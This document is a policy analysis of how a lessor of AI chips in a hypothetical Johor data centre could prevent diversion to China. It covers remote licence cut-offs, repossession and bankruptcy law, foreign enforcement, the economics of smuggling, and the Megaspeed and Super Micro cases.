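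The design would come too late for the Johor lease. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common. The lease's H100s are already made, and nobody can add circuits to them. Petrie has also proposed a firmware version that would use security features in existing chips. It could be ready sooner, but a skilled attacker might need to defeat only one point in each chip.

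### Licence length and location

A lessor setting the length of each licence would have to weigh fast cut-offs against reliability. A customer with month-long licences could still pass the EU threshold after renewals stopped, while a broken network link could stop a whole cluster that needs new licences every hour. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

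The allowance limits operations rather than hours, so how long it lasts depends on how heavily the chip is used. The authoriser has to set it for a chip running at full speed, or honest users would run out early. A one-day allowance would therefore last two and a half days at 40% utilisation, and the Johor cluster could do about 8.6 × 10^23 operations before it stopped.

The allowance also returns to zero when the chip loses power, so if someone unplugged the Johor chips and took them to Shenzhen, the chips would need new licences before they could do any work. But the owner passes on the licence requests, so an accomplice in Johor could forward requests from Shenzhen and send back the licences. To prevent that, the authoriser would have to combine the licences with a location check.

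The site also has to send every request outside the building. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of outgoing data, although 10,000 random numbers of 128 bits each would come to 160 kilobytes. Both amounts are tiny for a data centre, but a site that keeps its computers off outside networks for security may object to sending out any data.

A milder version would slow the chips down. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* suggests, among other mechanisms, revoking an operating licence and restricting the speed of the links between chips. That would badly disrupt a large training run, whose chips constantly pool their results, but leave many smaller jobs alone. A hospital renting eight chips in Johor, for example, might barely notice. The provider could therefore act on weaker evidence than it would want before shutting down the building.

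Burga would encourage chipmakers to develop such features, which nobody yet knows how to mandate safely, by letting them export more chips in return. For buyers in countries such as Malaysia, the proposal would have cut the AI Diffusion Rule's licence-free limit from about 1,700 H100s a year to 200, unless the chips had approved security features. But Burga acknowledges that many of the features need years of research and that all of them could be circumvented, and advises against relying on them to justify exports to China or Russia.

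### Kill switches in Congress

The Chip Security Act, the location-verification bill, would not require an off-switch. Huizenga (2026) offered a version of it for the defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Under that text, nothing in the measure directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area.

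The clause on kill switches means that the bill doesn't order the department to require one. The CAIS Action Fund overstates the clause by claiming that the bill forbids them. Another clause preserves whatever enforcement powers the department has under other laws. The bill's follow-up studies could also lead to further requirements. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which criticised the original bill, expected those studies to consider kill switches and slowing chips down. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the department could then require a kill switch.

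Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, wants to go further than the Act. Before its introduction in 2025, he told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up unless they were licensed under export controls. Infobae, following an interview in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that Foster now plans a separate bill for 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

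A lessor would need to know whether these licences expired. A single check that the chip's first owner was entitled to it might stop a smuggler, but it would not stop the Johor operator, whose breach comes long after installation. A licence that had to be renewed could deal with both. It would also give whoever issued the renewals continuing power over every foreign data centre that used the chips, and foreign governments would probably object to that.

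### Taking servers back under American law

Without a switch, the provider has to rely on repossession. Under section 9-609 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a secured lender may take equipment after a default or make it unusable where it is. Section 2A-525 gives a lessor similar rights over leased goods. The lender or lessor may act without going to court only if it can do so without breaching the peace.

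The Code does not define "breach of the peace". American courts commonly find one when a creditor uses or threatens force, breaks a lock, or continues after someone at the scene objects. A borrower can't waive the rule in advance. A leasing company's crew might therefore be able to collect crates of servers from an open loading bay, but if a guard at a data centre told them to leave, they would probably have to stop and get a court order, which a sheriff or marshal can enforce.

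Neither section mentions remote shut-offs, although the right to make equipment unusable looks promising for chips because a lessor with a remote switch wouldn't have to send anyone. The lessor could also face claims from innocent customers if it stopped their work along with the breaching customer's. Relying on the Code alone would therefore be unwise. The lessor should get the operator's express consent to the switch and require the operator to tell its customers about it.

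A lender that repossesses chips and sells them must make every part of the sale commercially reasonable, and must pay the borrower anything left over after the debt and other valid claims. A true lessor is recovering its own property, so it can store the chips or choose a new user who accepts monitoring over one who offers more money. This is a practical advantage of an operating lease for a provider that cares about how the chips are used as well as about payment.

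Even a true lessor may be unable to make the lessee deliver the chips to the depot it prefers. Under section 2A-525, a lease can require the lessee to assemble the goods after a default at a place "reasonably convenient to both parties". A court might not consider a warehouse in Texas convenient for a company in Johor. The provider should plan to collect the chips near the lessee, pay for the rest of the journey, and claim the cost later.

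### Bankruptcy

If the operator files for bankruptcy in the United States, section 362 of the Bankruptcy Code automatically bars creditors and lessors from taking property from the company, or exercising control over the company's property, without the court's permission. This automatic stay covers leased servers in the operator's possession, even if the lessor can prove that it has title to them.

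The stay gives the company time to decide which contracts to keep. Under section 365, it must normally meet lease obligations that fall due 60 days or more after the case begins, and it must cure its defaults if it keeps the lease. The Johor cluster could do about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in the first 60 days, twice the EU threshold. A lessor can ask the court for protection or for permission to act sooner, but the judge will mostly consider the financial interests at stake, since those are what bankruptcy judges usually have to protect.

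Congress has given aircraft lessors a repossession right that it has not given chip lessors. Section 1110 of the Bankruptcy Code lets them recover an aircraft 60 days into an airline's bankruptcy unless the airline agrees to perform the lease and cures its defaults.

The stay does not apply to governments enforcing their police and regulatory powers, unless they are collecting money. A regulator might therefore be able to order dangerous computing to stop when the chips' owner could not. It is less clear whether a provider could stop renewing run licences after a bankruptcy filing. The provider could argue that it had done nothing, but the bankrupt company could argue that the provider was exercising control over its business. A judge might well order the provider to keep issuing licences as long as the company paid. For safety, it would be better for a regulator to hold the power to refuse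 licences.

A Johor company would be more likely to enter insolvency proceedings in Malaysia. Malaysia's Companies Act 2016 has a procedure called judicial management, in which a court appoints a judicial manager to try to rescue the company. While the court's order is in force, initially for six months, owners can't repossess goods leased to the company without permission from the court or the judicial manager.

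### Foreign courts and treaties

Even if the provider chooses New York law for its lease, only Malaysian officers can lawfully force the operator in Johor to open the hall, and they need an order from a Malaysian court. The provider must persuade that court that it owns the chips and that the operator is in default. It may also have to deal with the landlord, who may be owed rent, and with the operator's other creditors, who would prefer the servers to stay.

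A judgment from an American court would be of limited help. Malaysia has a system for registering judgments from certain countries, including Britain and Singapore, but it doesn't include the United States and covers only orders to pay money. Arbitration is usually a better choice because Malaysia has joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires its courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards except on limited grounds. The provider would still have to apply to a Malaysian court to enforce the award and get an export permit for the hardware.

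The Cape Town Convention of 2001 gives aircraft owners and lenders standard remedies against an airline that defaults, and an international register in which to record their interests. Separate protocols apply the convention to aircraft, railway vehicles, space assets, and machinery for mining, farming and construction, but none covers servers in a data centre.

Countries could write a protocol for chips. The Convention allows new protocols for high-value mobile equipment if each item can be individually identified, and AI chips have serial numbers. A $30,000 chip is worth far less than an airliner, though, so the register might list servers or racks instead. It would also need updating when repairs moved chips between servers.

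An older treaty, the 1988 Ottawa Convention on International Financial Leasing, comes closer. It covers business equipment in general and protects a foreign lessor's title against the lessee's creditors. It could cover a lease of AI servers, but only about ten countries have joined, and the United States and Malaysia have not. It also applies to financial leases, in which the rent broadly pays for the equipment, so it might not cover an operating lease designed to leave the provider with valuable chips at the end.

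### Replacing the operator

Lenders may not want the servers back, because the chips earn nothing until they are installed in another building with enough power and cooling. If the move took 90 days, the Johor lessor would lose about $17.7 million in rent, on top of the $10 million assumed earlier for collecting, testing and shipping. The lessor would save much of that money if another company could take over the cluster in its present hall.

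In *The Continuity Stack*, a newsletter article, Perera (2026) interprets the agreement for an $8.5 billion CoreWeave loan to mean that the lenders are financing the right to keep a cluster earning after its first operator fails. In this reading, they need not only identified hardware but also site access, transferable warranties, the rights required to operate the equipment, and electricity, without which even valuable chips can't earn the money to repay the loan.

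Lenders can prepare for a default by negotiating step-in rights, which let them take over the defaulting company's contracts or appoint another company to do so. A replacement in Johor would need the landlord's agreement, administrator passwords, software licences, technicians and customers willing to stay. CoreWeave's $3.1 billion loan included part of this arrangement, since the borrowing subsidiary had to try to get access agreements from its landlords.

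Changing the operator could give the provider better control than removing the servers. The new operator could examine the customer accounts within days and stop the undisclosed customer's work while the servers stay in place. The provider could also write stricter terms into the new lease. But a transfer between companies in Malaysia may need an American licence, so the provider should find an eligible replacement operator in advance.

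The lenders may also resist a cut-off because they want the cluster to keep earning. Clifford Chance point out that customers may have the right to stop paying if service falls below the agreed level. Suspending the Johor cluster to investigate one customer could therefore interrupt payments from all the others and put the loan in default. A lender with step-in rights might prefer to keep everyone connected during the legal dispute, including the customer who caused the problem. The financing documents should give priority to a regulator's suspension order and allow the borrower some extra time to pay if one is issued.

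### Aircraft held in Russia

Even good title and a treaty may not help if the host government sides with the lessee. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian airlines held more than 400 aircraft owned by foreign leasing companies. The aircraft were commonly estimated to be worth around $10 billion. EU sanctions gave the lessors until 28 March to end the leases. Russia was a party to the Cape Town Convention and its aircraft protocol, so on paper the lessors had strong rights to repossess the aircraft.

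The Russian government banned the export of the aircraft on 10 March. Bermuda, where many of them were registered, suspended their airworthiness certificates two days later. President Putin then signed a law that let the airlines register them in Russia. Boeing and Airbus stopped supplying parts and support, but the airlines kept many of the aircraft flying with parts from intermediaries and from other aircraft.

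AerCap, the largest aircraft lessor, recovered 22 aircraft and left 113 behind. It took a charge of $2.7 billion in the first quarter of 2022. Air Lease, an American lessor, wrote off about $800 million. Some of the money came back through settlements with Russian insurers. In September 2023, for example, AerCap received $645 million for 17 aircraft and five spare engines that it had leased to Aeroflot and its subsidiary Rossiya.

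AerCap and other lessors also sued their own insurers in London over 147 aircraft and 16 engines (*Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims*, 2025). The insurers disputed whether the lessors had lost the aircraft and, if so, which part of their policies applied. In June 2025 Mr Justice Butcher ruled that the lessors had lost them on 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect, and that the loss fell under their war-risk cover, which included detention by a government. He awarded AerCap about $1.035 billion. His date for the loss was 18 days before the EU deadline for ending the leases, so if the aircraft were lost by that date, following the contractual steps correctly could not have saved them.

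The Johor lessor faces a similar danger if Malaysia, or any other host country, forbids the servers to leave. It might get its money back through insurance or a settlement, but the operator would still have the chips. That might satisfy an investor, but it would not help a regulator worried about a training run. The lessor should check whether its insurance covers seizure by a government, and whether the limit for that risk is lower than for theft or fire.

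Chip owners are worse off than aircraft owners in some respects. Airliners fly abroad, where lessors can ask a friendly court to hold them, and AerCap recovered 22 aircraft by acting promptly. Servers stay in the data centre, so their owners don't get that chance. An airline also needs certificates that other countries recognise to fly there, while a data centre can sell computing over a network without one. Servers are also easier to hide than aircraft, because an operator can split 1,250 of them into small lots.

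Chips may be easier to cut off than aircraft, which a lessor can't safely stop by remote control. A chip that needed a daily licence would stop working within days wherever it was, if the mechanism held. A government that seized the Johor cluster would have 10,000 chips it couldn't use without defeating the licence system. But it would have plenty of time and engineers to try, and Petrie regards that kind of attack as the hardest to resist. A government that foresaw such a dispute might also refuse to let its data centres buy the chips.

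## Where the lessee's interests part from the provider's

Repossession is slow and expensive, so a provider would much rather lease to a company that would lose money by breaking the lease. The Johor operator might still be tempted to sell its leased chips, because a smuggler will pay as much for a leased chip as for an owned one, and the operator has paid only a small part of the chip's price.

### The gain from diverting one chip

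A lessee that cares only about money gains from diverting a chip when

G > p(D + V + F).

Here *G* is what the lessee makes from the diversion, *p* the chance of getting caught, *D* the deposit it forfeits, *V* the profit it would have made from continued access to the provider's chips, and *F* the penalties. All amounts are per chip.

G depends on the black-market price. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates how many AI chips smugglers have taken to China, says that smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The premium varies a lot. In one case the paper lists, chips worth about $50 million sold for about $103 million, while in another, chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million.

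A $30,000 chip resold at 1.5 times its original price brings in $45,000. A buyer that paid $30,000 for the chip gains only the $15,000 premium by diverting it. A lessee that sells the chip after two months has paid about $1,200 in rent and gains nearly $44,000.

Suppose either company expects $10,000 of profit from future access, which for the lessee works out at about 29 cents per chip per hour over four years. US law caps the civil fine for an export violation at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a large order, that is at most $60,000 for each $30,000 chip. Dividing G by the sum of the losses gives the chance of discovery at which diversion stops paying:

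| Who diverts the chip | G | D | V | F | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $15,000 | None | $10,000 | $60,000 | 21% |
| Lessee without a deposit | $44,000 | None | $10,000 | $60,000 | 63% |
| Lessee with a deposit | $44,000 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 | 52% |
| Shell company with a deposit | $44,000 | $15,000 | None | None | Diversion pays even at 100% |

Epoch AI assumes in its median case that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. That rate would just about deter the buyer in the table, but not the lessee. Real deterrence is probably weaker, because agencies often settle for less than the maximum fine. At twice the normal price, it would take a 43% chance of discovery to deter even the buyer.

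A lease makes diversion harder to hide. A buyer doesn't have to return its chips, but the Johor operator must eventually return 10,000 of them or explain why it can't. Until then, the rent payments are poor evidence that the chips are still there. An operator that had sold a chip for $45,000 could pay two years' rent on it and still have $30,000 left.

### Companies that penalties cannot reach

Penalties fail against a shell company because it has no assets to seize and no future business to lose. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the publication Transformer that the shell companies used in smuggling disappear. A 2026 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party lists several alleged examples, including a property company in Tampa, Florida. In another case, Singapore police raided 22 locations, arrested nine people and charged three.

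Prosecutors can still charge the people behind a company. In November 2026, the US Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

The largest of these cases concerns servers that press reports identify as Super Micro's, although the indictment doesn't name the maker. In March 2026, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against a co-founder of the manufacturer, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Prosecutors allege the three directed a Southeast Asian company to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own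 use. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Prosecutors say the defendants later showed non-working replicas to the manufacturer's auditors.

The broker, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. The manager was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

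Conspiring to violate export controls carries up to 20 years in prison, which may deter an executive in California far more than a fine on the company would. The threat of prison does much less to deter an organiser who lives where American police can't make arrests.

### Deposits, staged delivery and frequent checks

A lessee that vanishes loses its deposit even if no one ever finds the company, so a deposit is more useful than a fine against a shell company. But the deposit would have to exceed the $44,000 gain per chip. For the whole Johor fleet that means more than $440 million, and the operator could buy the chips for $300 million. No honest customer would accept those terms. The provider would do better to require a guarantee from a parent company with assets, or refuse to lease to a company that has no record of running a data centre.

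A smaller deposit helps with an established operator, but it is still expensive. A deposit of $15,000 per chip comes to $150 million. If the operator borrows that sum at 8.5% and the deposit earns 4%, the operator pays a net $6.75 million a year, which adds more than 9% to the rent.

With staged delivery, the provider supplies 1,000 chips a month and sends each batch only after checking the previous ones. An operator that steals the first batch gains $44 million but loses the $100 million of profit it expected from the full lease. Even if discovery is certain, theft becomes profitable once the third batch arrives, because the gain is then $132 million. The $15,000 deposit delays that point to the fourth batch. Staging limits early losses and forces a dishonest lessee to run a real data centre for a few months, but it doesn't protect the provider from one that is prepared to wait. Promising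 newer chips later would give the operator more to lose after the last delivery.

More frequent checks reduce the number of chips that can leave before the provider notices. The Super Micro allegations give a rough idea of how fast chips might leave. In that case, $510 million worth of servers allegedly left in about three weeks, and they held about 16,000 chips, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips involved in the case. At 5,000 chips a week, the operator could empty the Johor hall between quarterly inspections. A weekly check would stop it after 5,000 chips, worth $220 million to it, which is still more than the lost profit. A daily check would make theft unprofitable by stopping it after about 700 chips, worth $31 million.

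Removing servers from a working data hall would probably be slower than redirecting new ones, which helps the provider. But the calculation assumes that somebody stops the trucks the next day. To do that, the provider would need an agreement with the landlord and a contact in Malaysian customs in addition to the location check.

A working cut-off would reduce G itself, because a smuggler won't pay $45,000 for a chip that will stop working within days unless somebody renews its licence. It is the only measure here that deters shell companies as well as established ones, but the H100s in Johor don't have the circuits it requires.

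### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is 66 times the Johor fleet and would be about a third of China's AI compute.

The estimate combines two calculations. Epoch AI's researchers first added up the publicly alleged smuggling cases, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases to get a median of about 530,000. They then multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by each seller's likely sales and got about 700,000.

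In the first calculation, nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total comes from the servers in the Super Micro case and those supposedly missing from Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that many of these chips never reached China, but nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In the main text of its report, the range for the share of smuggling that is detected is 10–80%, while in a footnote it is 10–60%.

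CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of around 140,000. Epoch AI reached similar figures for that year but used part of CNAS's method in its second calculation, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Trade records provide separate evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Epoch AI calls this pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Two countries can record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, but this gap is large.

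### Megaspeed

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within a few years, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). It had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 over possible diversion, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation. The authorities had disclosed no charges as of November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance.

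The suspicion that chips are missing rests mainly on a difference between two counts. According to the Bloomberg figures that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000, enough to fill five Johor clusters, might be in China, in storage or somewhere Nvidia didn't look.

On 23 November 2026, BIS put Megaspeed, its parent company and several related firms on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. American companies need a licence to supply a listed company, and BIS will probably refuse it. The listing reflects the government's judgement that the companies pose a risk, not a court's finding that they broke the law.

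Megaspeed's records show that a customer can commit billions of dollars to a cloud company's hardware. Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals covering $13.3 billion of deals, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline is in Singapore dollars. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion from Apex, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba, for 615 computing systems. Another is a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, so if the systems were similar, the deposit may have covered roughly their full price.

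This deposit went from the customer to the cloud company, the opposite of what the Johor provider would want. A cloud company that buys hardware with its customer's money has less of its own to lose if the hardware disappears. In 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary also pledged equipment to Apex, which could claim it if the subsidiary broke certain obligations, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. The draft Johor lease sensibly bans such pledges without consent, since a customer with a claim on the chips may try to take them.

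The records do not identify who used the computing power or show that any hardware reached China. BIS also put Apex on the Entity List. Alibaba disputes the decision and says it never diverted chips in breach of American restrictions.

Bloomberg separately found that companies had pledged servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including one large rack, as collateral for loans at a data centre in Shanghai. Megaspeed's founder has ties to companies that invested in that data centre, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA-Powered Servers Surface at Alice Huang-Linked China Site*. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed diverted the servers, and how they reached China is unknown. The loans suggest that restricted chips keep some of their financial value in China, which helps explain why smugglers can charge so much for them.

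### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

The Johor operator can profit from Chinese demand without moving any chips. According to press reports cited by the House committee, ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. If each B200 has the computing power of two and a half H100s, that is nine times the capacity of the Johor cluster. The build-out was worth more than $2.5 billion, about 25 times the value of the hardware Aolani reportedly had before. AsiaOne reports that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies around $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in the region.

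Much of this business was legal until the November 2026 rule. The committee calls it a loophole, though an operator might fairly see it as finding customers. A lessor that objected would have had to rely on its contract.

Restricting legal access to chips may make smuggling more profitable. In April 2025, the United States imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20, which Chinese companies had been buying legally. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips in the following three months, and Epoch AI attributes the increase in smuggling that year partly to changes in export controls. If Chinese companies can no longer rent enough capacity abroad, they may pay more for smuggled chips, and the Johor operator would gain more by diverting its own.

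### Idle chips and secret customers

The operator pays rent on all 10,000 chips even if customers want only 6,000. At the March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, renting the other 4,000 to an undisclosed customer for six months would bring in about $41 million. Electricity and cooling might cost $3 million, leaving a gain of $38 million. If discovery would cost the operator the $100 million profit it expected from the lease, the chance of discovery would have to be at least 38% to deter it.

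If the chips would otherwise be busy, the secret customer has to outbid an honest one. A 5% higher price would bring in only $2 million more, and a 2% chance of discovery would be enough to deter the operator. The provider should therefore check customer accounts most carefully when demand is weak and chips might sit idle. It could also make disclosure less burdensome by promising to answer within two days when the operator proposes a customer, or by taking back idle chips and reducing the rent.

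Customers also have honest reasons for secrecy, especially if the chip supplier is a competitor. Google designs the TPUs that Anthropic leases, and it also sells models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic would naturally be reluctant to share its training schedule with Google.

An independent auditor could check the customer accounts without passing them to the provider. The auditor would need to see affiliates' accounts too. Megaspeed's records include about $300 million in cloud-service agreements between its Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). An auditor who saw only the Malaysian company's accounts would find another Megaspeed company listed as the customer.

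### Wear on returned chips

A lessee that must return its chips has less reason than an owner to look after them. It might save money on cooling by letting them run hotter, leaving the provider with hardware that passes the return test but fails soon afterwards.

The draft lease makes the operator pay for failures during the term. On Velo3D's scale, the payment would fall to $15,000 for a chip that failed at the end of the fourth year, but the provider expected the chip to be worth only $9,000 by then. The operator would therefore have good reason to keep its chips working until the lease ends. The remaining conflict is over damage that appears afterward.

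Aircraft lessors often deal with wear by charging for each flight hour, which requires airlines to report how much they fly. A chip lessor could collect a small fee for each hour of heavy use. The lessor would then have a commercial reason to ask for the usage totals that a safety regulator also wants, but the operator would have a reason to under-report them.

### Fear of being cut off

A cut-off that deters smugglers may also deter honest customers. At $2.35 an hour, the Johor cluster earns $564,000 a day, so a mistaken 30-day suspension would cost the operator about $17 million. If the operator put the chance of this at 5% a year, the expected loss would be about $850,000 a year, or just over 1% of the rent. A modest discount or a promise of compensation might therefore satisfy a commercial operator, but a defence ministry or hospital might refuse the risk at any price.

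Customers may ask for guarantees of continuity, such as advance notice of a suspension or licences held by a third party that would keep the chips running during a dispute. These guarantees can defeat the purpose of the cut-off. With 30 days' notice, for example, the cluster could reach the EU's training threshold before it stopped. Compensating customers after a wrongful suspension would weaken the cut-off less than giving them notice before every suspension.

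Another response is to stockpile, as China has done with chipmaking machines. The House committee reports that China's share of ASML's sales of deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, a less advanced type that most Chinese factories could still buy, rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Some of the rise presumably reflects the ordinary expansion of Chinese chipmaking, but buyers also had reason to expect tighter controls. The committee also cites an Institute for Progress analysis that found that all known teardowns of Huawei's AI chips had revealed stockpiled foreign components. A Johor operator that feared a cut-off could buy a reserve of chips outright, and the lease would not cover them.

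Customers can also switch suppliers. The committee says analysts generally compare Huawei's Ascend 910C to the H100, so an operator that wanted only H100-class chips could in principle use the Ascend instead, though it would pay much more. The Institute for Progress estimated that the Ascend costs nearly three times as much per unit of performance as the B30A, a proposed Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Transformer also describes Chinese suppliers as far behind in quality and scale.

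Distrust may matter as much as price. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia about location tracking. The questions are evidence that Chinese officials are suspicious, but they don't show that a backdoor exists, and Beijing also has an industrial reason to discourage purchases of American chips. But a Malaysian customer with no such motive might well share the suspicion.

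### What host governments want

Malaysia benefits from a full data centre in Johor whether the customers are American or Chinese. But it also needs American chips. In the November rule, the Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA.

Malaysia has taken some action against diversion. The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*, based on AFP's reporting, says customs officers intercepted at least five illicit shipments of high-end chips in 2026. The authorities were investigating Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix, and in November they advised data centres to cut links with companies on the American blacklist. The trade ministry says Speedmatrix is allowed to import servers into Malaysia but not to export them.

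These measures support the Johor provider's interest in keeping the chips where they are, but Malaysia might not help the provider evict an operator whose Chinese customers had broken no Malaysian law. The export ban also has a drawback for a lessor, which may eventually want to move its own servers out of the country.

Singapore, a major shipping hub, wants to keep its reputation with the United States without taking over American enforcement. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has said Singapore is working with Washington to stop companies from exploiting the country for illegal chip transfers. Transformer reports that Singapore brought fraud charges against the three men in the server case that the House committee describes.

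The Chinese government has little reason to help the provider. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so smugglers can look for customers there fairly openly. American inspectors checking on restricted chipmaking tools need permission from the Chinese authorities, which can take weeks or months, and Chinese security staff escort them. A lessor that traced its chips to a Chinese data centre could hardly expect quicker access.

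### What providers lose by enforcing

A provider may also lose money by enforcing a lease. Suppose the Johor operator commits a serious breach with two years left and about $144 million in rent still to pay, and market rents have fallen by 30%. If the provider ends the lease, spends three months and $10 million moving the chips, and leases them out again at the lower rent, it will receive about $78 million after costs. That is $66 million less than the original lease would have brought in, and the provider can try to recover the difference from the operator, which may not have the money. If market rents had risen by 30% instead, the provider would come out about $10 million ahead. Providers are therefore most likely to overlook a breach when chips are plentiful and easy to replace.

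Lenders have the same problem, since they depend on that rent for repayment.

Chipmakers earn as much from a sale to a smuggler as from one to an honest customer. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants aimed to drive sales and deceived the manufacturer's compliance team. If that is true, some people at the company were trying to enforce the rules while others there profited from getting around them.

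Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, the month after the Commerce Department asked for its sales records. IBTimes UK reports that Nvidia had originally approved Megaspeed within four days. This suggests that government pressure led Nvidia to cut off a customer that its ordinary checks had passed, though it may have had other reasons to act then. Nvidia says it follows export rules and is cooperating with investigators. In July 2026, it warned that proposed restrictions in Southeast Asia could have "a material impact on our business", according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. By the end of November, it was requiring some foreign cloud companies to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence.

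Other suppliers may have useful information but no commercial reason to share it. Bloomberg used a serial number to trace the large Blackwell rack in Shanghai to the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte, which declined to say who had bought it, citing company policy.

The House committee argues that exporters don't check customers adequately because civil penalties are tightly capped and criminal violations are hard to prove. That is plausible, but the committee offers no survey of exporters to support it, and some penalties are large. The committee itself reports that TSMC faced a potential $1 billion penalty after making parts that ended up in Huawei's processors. The committee wants chief executives to certify high-risk licence applications personally, which would at least make it harder for a company to treat a fine as a business expense.

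Governments can be slow to act too. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports Senator Maria Cantwell's complaint that the Commerce Department delayed restricting Megaspeed despite repeated warnings. The department began investigating the company in 2024 but did not blacklist it until November 2026. Investigators may need to keep a case quiet while they collect evidence, but a lessor watching for an official warning would have had none for about two years.

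Letting the provider keep a forfeited deposit would offset some of the cost of enforcement. In the Johor example, the $150 million deposit would more than cover the $66 million loss. But keeping the deposit would also tempt the provider to invent a breach, especially if it wanted the chips back for a customer who would pay more. An independent party should therefore hold the deposit and release only enough to cover the provider's proven losses. The rest should go to a fund that pays for inspections.
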